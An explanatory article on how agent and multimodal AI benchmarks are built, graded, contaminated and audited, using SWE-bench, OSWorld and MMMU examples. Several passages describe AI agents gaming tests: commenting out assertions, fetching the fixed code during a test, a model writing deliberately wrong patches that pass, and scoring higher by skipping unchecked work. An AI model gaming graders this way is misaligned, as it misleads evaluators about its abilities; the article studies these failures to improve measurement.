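# Benchmarks for agentic and multimodal AI systems: how they are built, contaminated and gamed

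## What is a benchmark for agents or multimodal systems made of?

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. People use benchmarks to compare AI systems and track their progress. In the simplest kind, the system gives one reply to each question on a list, and the replies are checked against an answer key. *Agents* are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a command line or a web browser. In an agent benchmark, the system works in a computer environment and is scored on what it gets done. *Multimodal* benchmarks test whether a system can use images, video or audio as well as text. Some benchmarks do both, for example by having an agent operate a desktop computer from screenshots.

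### The parts

A *task* consists of an instruction and a criterion for success. An exam question needs little else, but an agent also needs an *environment* to act in (a code repository, a website, a whole desktop) and an *agent harness*, sometimes called a scaffold. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools and decides when a run ends. Because a language model only produces text, the harness repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and feeds the output back to it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for developers, concludes that a test of "an agent" always tests the model and the harness together.

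The *grader* determines whether the task was done. It can be a suite of software tests, a check of the environment's final state, a text match, a judging model or a person. A grader can read the *transcript*, the full record of the model's messages and tool calls, or inspect only the result. In Anthropic's example, an agent's final message may include a claim that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Since a model's output varies from run to run, evaluators often run each task several times. The total score is usually the percentage of tasks done.

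*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of desktop tasks, formalizes the interaction between agent and environment as a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of acting step by step on incomplete information. At step *t*, the environment is in a state *s*ₜ, and the agent receives an observation *o*ₜ, such as a screenshot, which reveals only part of that state. The agent then chooses an action *a*ₜ, which moves the environment to a new state *s*ₜ₊₁. The loop repeats until the agent declares itself finished or runs out of steps, and a reward function then assigns a score from 0 to 1.

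An exam question is the trivial case of the same scheme, with one observation, one action and no environment to change. When a task takes more steps, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, and there may be many good ways to reach the same goal, so an answer key is no longer enough. An exam setter needs a sound question and a correct key, but the builder of an agent benchmark must also choose the software versions, the files in the environment, the internet access, the tools and the step limit, any of which can change the score.

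### One coding task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, from work that programmers had already done. On GitHub, a site that hosts software projects, users report bugs or request features in *issues*. Programmers answer with *pull requests*, proposed code changes that often include new tests. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that the projects had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the test files. They then ran each candidate's new tests with and without the rest of the fix. They discarded candidates that would not install or run, and those in which no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks, and almost nothing had to be written by hand.

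One of them, labeled django-11099, comes from Django, a Python framework for building websites. Django includes validators that decide which usernames a site will accept. A user, Grosse, reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that the validators accept names ending in a line break. They check each name against a pattern that permits letters, digits and a few symbols, and ends with `$` to mark the end of the text. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break. Grosse suggested stricter markers, `\A` for the start and `\Z` for the end.

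The agent receives this text and the repository from before the fix. It can't see the human solution or the tests used to grade it. A sensible agent would search for the validators, confirm the bug by trying a name with a line break at the end, edit the pattern and perhaps run the repository's existing tests. The agent's output is a *patch*, a file listing which lines to change.

The *reference solution*, or gold patch, is the change that Django's programmers actually made. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces it, and it alters one line in each of two validators:

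```
before:  ^[\w.@+-]+$
after:   ^[\w.@+-]+\Z
```

Django's programmers kept `^` as the start marker because they found that it behaves the same way as `\A` here. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion exactly would therefore produce a different patch from theirs. That patch should still pass, because the grader applies it to the repository and runs tests rather than comparing it with theirs.

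Those tests fall into two groups, which OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes. The *fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass once the bug is fixed. The *pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the human fix, and they catch patches that break something else. Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of the relevant file, shows roughly what they look like. One test runs a username validator over a list of good names, including "joe" and "René", and a list of bad ones, including "trailingnewline" with a line break at the end. The old code accepts that last name, so the test fails; with `\Z` in place it passes. A patch that rejected every username would also fail, because the validator must accept "joe". Other tests in the file check the password rules, for instance that a site should refuse "password" as too common, and a username fix should not affect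 their results.

The agent must pass both groups in full to resolve a task. The benchmark's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

Django-11099 is a very small task by SWE-bench standards. Jimenez and colleagues report that the average reference solution changes 32.8 lines across 1.7 files, in a codebase of about 438,000 lines, and that the average issue is 195 words long. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the right place to edit. In their original experiments, which did not use agents, a search program picked out files that looked relevant and the model had to write its patch in one attempt. The best model of 2023, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. By February 2026, the top score cited by OpenAI was 80.9%, but this was achieved with agents and on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. OpenAI and the benchmark's creators selected the subset in 2024, after software developers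 had screened out tasks that looked unfair.

### A desktop and a sheet of music

OSWorld has the same parts in a different environment. Each of its 369 main tasks runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the evaluator can reset to a saved state. A configuration file specifies which documents to download and which programs to open, so that the agent starts partway through someone's work. In the setting closest to human use, the agent sees only a screenshot and replies with mouse and keyboard commands such as `click(300, 540)`, where the numbers are a position on the screen. Xie and colleagues allowed the agent 15 steps per task.

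In one task, the agent must delete the cookies (small files that a website uses to recognise a visitor) that Amazon left in the browser. When the agent stops, a script fetches the cookie data from the virtual machine and checks whether any of Amazon's remain. The menus the agent used and the number of wrong clicks it made don't affect the result. The benchmark needed 134 separate checking functions because spreadsheets, email drafts and browser settings have too little in common for one program to check them all. Thirty of the tasks are deliberately impossible, often because a forum user had asked about a feature that does not exist, and the agent gets credit on these for declaring failure. Students who knew basic computing but not these particular programs completed about 72% of the tasks.

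*MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) keeps the exam format and adds images. It has about 11,500 college-level questions, 94% of them multiple choice, with images that range from paintings to chemical structures. One question shows two notes on a musical stave and asks for the interval between them. The options are a perfect 6th, a compound perfect 4th, a major 6th and a minor 6th. The notes are G and E flat, so the answer is a minor 6th. GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time, misread them as F and D and chose the major 6th, which is the correct interval for those two notes.

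There is no environment here, and a program grades each reply by extracting the chosen option and matching it against the answer key. Even this requires decisions that aren't visible in the final score. If the program finds no valid answer in a multiple-choice reply, it picks an option at random, so a model that gives no useful answers still gets some points.

### Does the score measure what its name promises?

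Testers call this question *validity*. A score on SWE-bench is, literally, the share of certain Python issues for which a patch passed certain tests. People read it as a measure of skill in software engineering, and the step from the one to the other needs an argument. Jimenez and colleagues were frank about part of the gap, noting that code from a model can pass the tests and still be less thorough, efficient or readable than a person's. Yue and colleagues likewise thought that an expert-level AI would have to do well on MMMU, but that doing well would not prove expertise. (An image question that a model can answer without the image is a more awkward case, since it does not test vision at all.)

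Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), list developers, users and independent evaluators among those who rely on benchmarks, including for decisions about real-world use. Developers also use benchmarks in their own safety rules. In 2024, OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several tests of whether a model's autonomy had reached the "medium" risk level in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. For that purpose, a score that is too low can do as much harm as one that is too high.

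A benchmark score can mislead because the tasks are too narrow, and better grading will not fix that. The score can also be wrong as a count of the tasks that the system solved by its own ability. Most problems with current benchmarks are of this second kind, and they have several sources.

*Training contamination* means that a model's training data included test questions, answers or close copies of them. OpenAI compares it to giving students the problems and solutions before the exam. Django's code and its history are public, so a model may remember that `$` became `\Z` in that file. Its patch would then be correct but would show very little about how it handles a bug that nobody has fixed yet.

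In *run-time contamination*, the agent finds the answer during the test. If the agent working on the username bug can reach the internet, it could install a current version of Django, open the same file and copy the corrected line. Hamin and Edelman call this "solution contamination". Removing the fix from the training data would not prevent it.

*Grader gaming* is getting a passing score by exploiting a fault in the grader instead of doing the task. For example, a coding agent might find the assertion (a line that halts the program if a condition is false) that makes a test fail, and turn it into a comment so that it never runs. The test then passes, but the bug remains. Hamin and Edelman class both gaming and run-time contamination as cheating, which they define by the gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it was implemented. Applying this definition requires knowing the test's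 purpose, which is not always obvious. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5, given a flight-booking task, found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off. The grader marked this as a failure, but whether it was a clever solution or a broken rule depends on what the test's designers wanted to measure.

Sometimes the task itself is faulty. In one SWE-bench task, the issue reports that a scikit-learn function ignores one of its settings. The hidden test passes only if the function issues a warning with the exact wording that the programmers chose in a discussion the agent cannot see. OpenAI judged the task nearly impossible. When a grader fails a correct solution like this, the error is called *false rejection*. The opposite error, passing a wrong solution, is *false acceptance*. A single benchmark can contain many errors of both kinds, and they need not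 cancel out.

The same model can get very different scores depending on the setup. On SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of 300 tasks, OpenAI found GPT-4 listed at 2.7% with an early harness and at 28.3% with a later one called CodeR.

Selective reporting can mislead even if every published figure is accurate. Jimenez and colleagues ran Claude 2 with three different limits on how much text it received, got 1.96%, 1.87% and 1.22%, and gave the best as its result. They also published the other two, so readers can see how much the choice affected the result. If a company tried twenty versions of a model and published only the best score, readers could not tell how much of that score was luck.

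## How are tasks written and graded, and how often is the grading wrong?

### Where the tasks come from

Harvesting tasks from public repositories, as SWE-bench does, is the easiest way to get them, but nobody wrote those issues, fixes and tests for use in a benchmark. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), contributors and maintainers often work out a change in long discussions, and they write the tests to check that particular change. A different but correct solution can then fail.

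Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the realism of harvested tasks while filling in missing information. Their benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro*, has 1,865 such tasks from 41 repositories, and people checked each task and added the context an agent would need to solve it. Eighteen of the repositories are private and belong to startups.

The alternative is to pay experts to write new tasks. OpenAI did this for GDPval, a test of professional work that trained reviewers grade, and calls the approach resource-intensive. DeepSWE, from the company Datacurve, applies the idea to code. Epoch AI, a research organization, describes it as 113 original tasks across 91 open-source repositories. Each task has a hand-written grader that checks what the program does, not how the agent wrote it. Nobody has submitted the solutions to the projects, so an agent can't find them there.

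Experts, though, can know their own solution so well that they forget to write down what it assumes. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models compare the instruction, reference solution, grader and environment of each task in ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks that nine subject experts had helped to review. They found 12 defects, all confirmed by the benchmark's creators. One instruction names a file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different file. Another asks for molecules in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader checks for drug names such as "Foscarnet". Reviewers can miss such mismatches if they read each part of a task separately.

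For web tasks, builders can simulate a site or use a real one. A simulated site stays the same and resets after each run, but somebody has to build it, and its bugs can affect the results. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, where a limit on how often agents could use the sites stopped them from finishing tasks. Real sites don't have to be built, but they change over time. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of the 46 Chrome browser tasks in OSWorld had broken because websites had altered their layout, addresses or functions. This lowered the leading open-source agent's score on the Chrome tasks by 28 points.

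A program can generate tasks without limit if it can also check any answer. This is possible for some mathematical puzzles but not for most office work. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) describes a looser method, in which AI agents build benchmarks from existing data. The paper also reports a test of its grader, a judging model, using deliberately bad submissions on 142 coding tasks. The grader passed every original human patch and rejected every patch that only added a comment or belonged to a different task. But it passed 8–28% of patches that contained only the first half of the files in the real change.

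### What each kind of grader misses

Writing the grader can take more work than writing the task. OSWorld's builders spent about twice as much effort on graders as on tasks, according to *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026).

Test suites are easy to run, but they miss whatever their writers didn't think to test. Random inputs help only if they vary in the right ways. KernelBench asks for kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips, and compares their output with a reference on random data. The data's values varied, but its shape and memory layout never did. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this limited variation led the benchmark to overstate the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points.

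Checking the final state lets the agent take any route, which suits desktop and web tasks. The check fails if the task's author overlooked a valid end state, or if the right end state is too easy to reach. τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o, which could read the rules and look up bookings, passed 35%. On the retail tasks, the agent that does nothing passed only 6%.

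A grader can also check the wrong evidence. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites MedAgentBench, which grades a change to a medical record by the request the agent sent, without checking the record afterwards. In CVE-Bench, a test of hacking skill, one attack works by making a database pause. The grader searched the database log for SLEEP, the command that causes the pause, without checking whether the command had run. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting overestimate at 32.5%.

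Text matching is easy to run, but a strict match rejects correct answers that are worded differently, and a loose match passes an agent that lists every possible answer. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

A judging model can grade answers that are worded differently, but its own verdicts then have to be checked. WebArena's judge accepted an empty reply when the right answer was "N/A". In *Benchmark Factory*, up to one verdict in six changed when the grading was repeated. Switching the judge from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8 raised scores by about 11.5 points, although the agents' ranking did not change. A score from a judging model is therefore hard to interpret without the judge's name and version.

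The weakest graders check only an answer's format. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) surveys the graders of nine benchmarks and finds that one, ComtradeBench's, never compared the submitted values with the true ones, so invented figures in the right format could score as well as real ones.

### The arithmetic of grading errors

Suppose that an agent truly solves a share *p* of the tasks. The grader wrongly rejects a share *r* of the correct solutions and wrongly accepts a share *a* of the incorrect ones. The passes then consist of the correct solutions that survive and the incorrect ones that slip through:

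measured score = *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

In an invented example, there are 100 tasks, *p* = 60%, *r* = 20% and *a* = 10%. The agent solves 60 tasks, and the grader passes 48 of them. The agent fails the other 40, and the grader passes 4 of those. The measured score is 52%.

The highest expected score from this grader is 80%, which a perfect agent would get because *p* = 1 leaves only 1 − *r*. An agent that solves nothing would get 10%. Expected scores therefore span only 70 points, which shrinks the differences between agents. An agent that truly solves 70% of the tasks scores 59%, and its ten-point lead over the first agent falls to seven.

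The two errors cancel only at one level of ability, here *p* = 1/3. The grader overrates agents below that level and underrates those above it. As agents improve, they submit fewer wrong solutions, so false acceptance matters less and false rejection matters more. Near the ceiling, progress seems to stop even if the agents are still improving. OpenAI started its first audit after seeing a similar slowdown, in which the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

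The formula uses averages, but real grading errors cluster. One task may reject nearly every correct solution while the next rejects none.

### Correct solutions that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI reported on 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description didn't mention. Another 5.1% had other faults.

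An example of the first fault comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The issue is a request for type hints (notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds) to appear in pylint's diagrams. The human fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import that function by name, but the name appears nowhere in the issue. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function a different name fails before the tests start.

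The second example comes from SymPy, an algebra library. The task description covers only one issue, which is that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic misses the root zero. The original pull request fixed that and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the issue described but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. It picked them because a strong model had trouble with them, so faulty tasks were bound to be overrepresented. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of the full 500. If all 82 were impossible, the highest achievable score would be about 84%, roughly three points above the top score of 80.9%. But some may only be very hard to pass, and a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that nobody could pass from the description alone. The audit also provides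 little evidence about how often tests accept wrong solutions, because o3 would tend to pass tasks with lax tests every time, which would have kept them out of the sample.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, but within five months it had audited that benchmark too. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and past attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, where they could run the tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and identified 249 as broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

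Some of these faults make a task easier. The engineers named weak tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents' review did so for 4.1%. That leaves 23–25% of the benchmark with other faults. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score above about 77%, but one scored 80.3%, so at least some of them can be passed. Models sometimes pass by guessing what the hidden tests require, or because they have memorized it.

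People verified both benchmarks before release, and three engineers reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified. Human review removes some faults but doesn't guarantee that none remain.

Datacurve published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro in May 2026. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve drew 30 random tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 30 from DeepSWE, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether each patch really solved the problem. It reported 8.5% false acceptances and 24% false rejections for SWE-bench Pro, compared with 0.3% and 1.1% for DeepSWE.

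The values to use in the formula depend on what Datacurve's figures are percentages of. VentureBeat presents them as conditional rates, meaning that the grader rejected 24% of the correct solutions. Datacurve's own summary refers to "8% false positives and 25% false negatives", which could equally mean shares of all trials. In that case, nearly a third of all verdicts were wrong. If the agents had truly solved 60% of the trials, *r* would then be 40% rather than 24%, because the grader would have rejected 24 of every 60 correct solutions.

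Datacurve also has an interest in the result, because it built DeepSWE, which competes with SWE-bench Pro. The judge was a model rather than a panel of engineers, and the near-perfect figures for DeepSWE are Datacurve's own. OpenAI's audit supports the main complaint, that SWE-bench Pro often marks correct work as wrong, but it doesn't show whether DeepSWE does better.

### Wrong solutions that pass

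To find false acceptances, an auditor has to check solutions that passed or try to produce a wrong one that passes. Rajan (2026) took the second approach in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, using the model Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that were meant to be wrong and still pass, with up to three rounds of attempts per task. The model succeeded on 14 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for about six dollars in total model fees.

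This shows that the tests can accept wrong solutions, but not that they have accepted any from agents. Rajan therefore compared the scores of 134 submissions on the 14 weak tasks and the other 35. After adjusting for difficulty, as rated by human developers, submissions scored 14 points higher on the weak tasks. A higher score on those tasks is plausible, but the stated margin of error, about two points either way, is too small. All 134 submissions faced the same 49 tasks, and the 14 weak ones came from two projects, so some other feature of those tasks could explain part of the gap.

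Adding tests is the natural remedy, but the new tests can reject correct patches. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the bad patches. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 failed on the reference solution. One of them checked for the opposite of what a Django function is meant to do. A judging model that only read the tests had approved several of these faulty ones, and Rajan discovered the failures by running them.

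In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked whether software maintainers would accept code changes written by AI models. Four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes from five models, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, without being told whether a person or a model had written each change. The projects had merged all 47 fixes at the time, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, which gives some idea of how noisy expert judgement is.

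METR treated that 68% as a perfect score. Even with this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with the automated grader. Without it, the gap was 35 points. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

Only some of those are grading errors in the formula's sense. Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't fix the issue or broke other code, so these were false acceptances. Other patches worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. SWE-bench was never presented as a test of style, so that part of the gap is about what the score should measure. The comparison also put the agents at a disadvantage because they had one attempt, while a human contributor would normally revise after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may well be different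 for current models. METR also found that scores based on maintainers' decisions rose more slowly than scores based on tests, but it calls that evidence weak.

METR also checked for false rejections by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found a valid patch for only one issue. This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI drew its sample from tasks that o3 struggled with, and a patch may be wrong even when the task's tests are unfair.

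### Faults outside coding

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five web and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models judged every run from its transcript and screenshots, and people reviewed every case where the models disagreed, plus a sample of the rest. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the grader had rejected it. In another 4.7%, the task itself was broken.

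The kinds of failure varied by benchmark. WebArena's graders rejected correct work in 5 of 23 runs, including one where the agent had listed exactly the right book recommendations. AssistantBench, which uses the live web, had 5 broken runs out of 23. In one of them, the agent met an error on one search engine and a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep bots out) on the next. One OSWorld task required a battery percentage from a virtual machine that had no battery. The reviewers found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs of WorkArena, which checks specific records and fields in business software. With samples this small, one run changes a benchmark's rate by about four percentage points, so the differences between benchmarks are only a rough guide.

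The 10.7% is a share of failures, so it can't be used as *r*. If an agent scores 50% and the grader never passes a wrong solution, that error rate would mean a true score of about 55% and an *r* of just under 10%. For an agent that scores 90%, the true score would be only about one point higher than the measured one.

In the widest survey, *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 examined 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks and reported major faults in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate was 13.2% in mathematics, 14.1% in coding, 20.6% for agent and tool-use benchmarks, 24.7% for multimodal ones and about 42% in both medicine and safety. Human reviewers fully confirmed 73% of a sample of 56 major findings and at least partly confirmed 91%. The true rate may therefore be somewhat lower, although the auditor will also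 have missed some faults. Zhu and colleagues had earlier assessed ten popular agent benchmarks by hand, using their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. They judged that seven had graders that didn't reliably show whether the agent had succeeded, and that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the skill being tested, or fail despite having it.

### Do the errors change rankings or only levels?

According to the formula, if *r* and *a* are the same for every agent and add up to less than 1, scores shift and the gaps between them shrink, but the order stays the same. As long as the sum stays below 1, rankings can change only if *r* or *a* differs between agents.

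Dong, Zhan and Hu retested patches from the top 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified, using a stricter set of tests from an earlier project. The stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches. At that rate, an agent that scored 80% would lose about 14 percentage points. The rejection rate ranged from 10.8% to 23.2% across agents, a wider spread than chance would explain. Of the 18 pairs of leaderboard neighbours with different scores, 8 swapped places under the stricter tests.

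That sounds damning until one sees the comparison. Deleting the same share of passes at random also reversed about eight pairs. Neighbours were typically 0.2–0.4 points apart, one or two tasks out of 500, so their order had meant very little to begin with. The stricter tests did make a difference at a coarser scale. With the official tests, 23 of the 30 agents were statistically tied with the leader, and with the stricter ones only five were in the leading group. (This treats the stricter tests as correct, and they may have errors of their own.)

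Bigger reversals happen when agents work in different ways. METR estimated the length of task, in human working time, that each model could complete with a 50% success rate. GPT-5 ranked second of five models, at 39 minutes, when the automated grader scored the work, but tied for last, at 2 minutes, when maintainers judged it, because its code quality was much weaker than that of the Claude models. METR warns that these estimates are unstable, so the exact ranks shouldn't be relied on much. Still, when tests determine the ranking, a model can rank higher by leaving out work that the tests don't check.

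Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that ungraded runs explained the overall gap between two agents on an airline customer-service benchmark. A general-purpose agent trailed an agent built for that benchmark by 13 points on tasks involving the database. The general-purpose agent often ended conversations in a way that didn't trigger the grader, so only about half of its runs were graded, and the system recorded the rest as failures. When Liu graded the missing runs by the benchmark's own rule, without rerunning either agent, the overall gap closed.

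## How does test material get into training data, and how much does it raise scores?

Even a perfect grader would pass a patch that the model had memorized. In February 2026 OpenAI called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and stopped using it, partly for that reason. Outsiders can seldom check such claims directly, because most AI companies keep their training data secret. Researchers can instead trace how test material could have entered the data, and train their own models to measure how much it raises scores.

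### The routes

Language models are first trained on web crawls, which are bulk downloads of public pages. The questions in most benchmarks are online, and people copy them into new datasets, tutorials and papers. *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text* (Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues, 2023) advises treating any test that a crawler can reach as compromised. It also points out that evaluators send their questions to a company's servers to test its model, and the company may reserve the right to train on whatever users send, so even a secret test can leak the first time somebody runs it.

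Test material can get into training data even if the benchmark itself doesn't. A developer could delete every SWE-bench file from the training data and still have Django's repository, which includes the corrected username validator, and the programmers' discussion of the issue. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), frontier models reproduce SWE-bench's reference solutions far more often than comparable code from outside the benchmark. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) gives the example of a private genomics test written from published case reports. Nobody has leaked the questions, but the reports are in ordinary web crawls.

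Training data can also contain test material in altered form. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussion records and synthetic data (training text written by another model). Developers usually screen their data for long runs of words or characters that match a test, which misses paraphrases and translations because they contain no such runs. *CleanScore* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) matched far larger models after training on paraphrased or translated test material.

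In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for these variants in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. They searched all of the data from the later training stages and 1% of the web-scale data for "semantic duplicates", training items from which a model could learn to solve a test item. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a test of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. None of the published filters they tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The MBPP figure is less alarming because the fault lies as much with a test of textbook exercises as with the training data. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will include a few of those.

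Test material can also reach agents through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to a pass. These practice tasks need an environment and a grader, so builders collect them from the same public repositories as the tests. The pipeline described in *SWE-rebench* (2025) has produced over 21,000 coding tasks for practice and also supplies a benchmark. Its builders keep the benchmark fresh by using recent tasks, but another company collecting from the same projects could easily pick up the same issues. Developers also include test material by mistake. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports scores, word for word in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data. The team has since fixed the error, which outsiders probably would not have known about if the data had been secret.

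Finally, a developer can deliberately train on a test or write practice tasks that closely imitate it. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) calls the imitation "benchmaxxing" and uses "benchleaking" for cases where the test items end up in the training data. Filters that search for test items can't catch benchmaxxing, because there are none to find. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes a milder form that can happen without bad faith, when researchers keep whichever techniques raise the score on a popular benchmark and their methods come to fit that benchmark.

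### Source, question, answer

How much contamination raises a score depends on whether the model saw the source material for a question, the question itself, or the question with its answer.

Training on a paper seems to help a model complete sentences from it, but to do little for problems derived from the paper. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of question made from the same mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, three models scored 0.7–2.3 points lower on papers that appeared after their training cutoff, the date at which their training data ends. The drop was 3.5–5.3 points for three older models tested on an earlier collection of papers. But when a language model turned the papers' theorems into multi-step problems, eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on the later papers.

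For a coding agent, the source material is the repository. Having seen it in training helps, because much of the work is finding the right file. Whether this counts as contamination depends on the benchmark's purpose. Django's own programmers know where the validators are, and nobody calls that cheating. But familiarity with the repository matters if the score is supposed to predict how an agent will handle a company's private code.

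Training on a benchmark's questions alone should raise scores least, since the model reads them during the test anyway. But Jacovi and colleagues note that publishing the questions is still risky even if the answers stay hidden, because a developer may come across the questions, not recognise them as a test, and pay people to answer them for training.

Seeing question and answer together can push a score close to 100%.

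### Planting test questions on purpose

The cleanest way to measure how much test material raises scores is to plant some test questions in the training data, leave others out, and compare scores on the two sets. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024), Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues did this with seven multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained small models from scratch on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, a standard ratio for making the best use of a given amount of computing. They inserted the planted questions at random points in the data and held out 10,000 questions that no model saw.

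| Model size (parameters) | Questions never seen | Seen 4 times | Seen 12 times | Seen 144 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2% | 48.1% | 56.9% | 96.5% |
| 774 million | 49.2% | 64.8% | 81.3% | 96.1% |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1% | 67.6% | 82.3% | 95.4% |

Even a very small amount of test text can raise a model's score. One copy of 10,000 questions makes up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data, and Bordt and colleagues estimate that it could raise the score by as much as three points. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) found similar results when they reanalysed Hubble, a project that trained matching models with and without planted test documents. Scores rose by about one point with one copy, 21 with sixteen and 40 with 256.

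Memorization easily raises scores on multiple-choice tests, because the model only has to prefer one short option to a few others. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, planted between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of competition problems that require written solutions, in models' training data. Up to ten copies made almost no difference, but at around 100, scores rose sharply to near the maximum. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, every model's score fell to roughly zero, so the models had learned to recite solutions but not to do the mathematics. Reciting was harder when solutions were longer or when the model chose its words more randomly. An agent's run is much longer than a MATH solution and depends on what the tools return, so a model seems unlikely to memorize all of it. It doesn't have to,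 because the answer itself can be short, as with the two-character fix for the username bug.

Partial memory can also be worth more than one would guess. Zhang and Stadie work this out for forecasting tests, which grade a stated probability by its squared distance from what happened. Suppose a model would honestly have given 60% to an event that did occur. Its error is 0.4, and the penalty is 0.4² = 0.16. If a half-remembered news story moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, the penalty falls to 0.2² = 0.04. Half of the leaked information has bought three quarters of the possible gain. In general, if the leak closes a share *w* of the distance and *b* is the honest penalty, then

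gain = *b* − (1 − *w*)²*b* = *b* × *w*(2 − *w*)

The gain is largest where *b* is large, so contamination raises a model's score most on the questions it would otherwise have got badly wrong. Zhang and Stadie checked this by training two copies of a model on the same articles, but with the outcomes removed for one copy. The gain was 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of the questions than on the easiest fifth, though the gain on the hardest fifth was smaller than the formula predicts.

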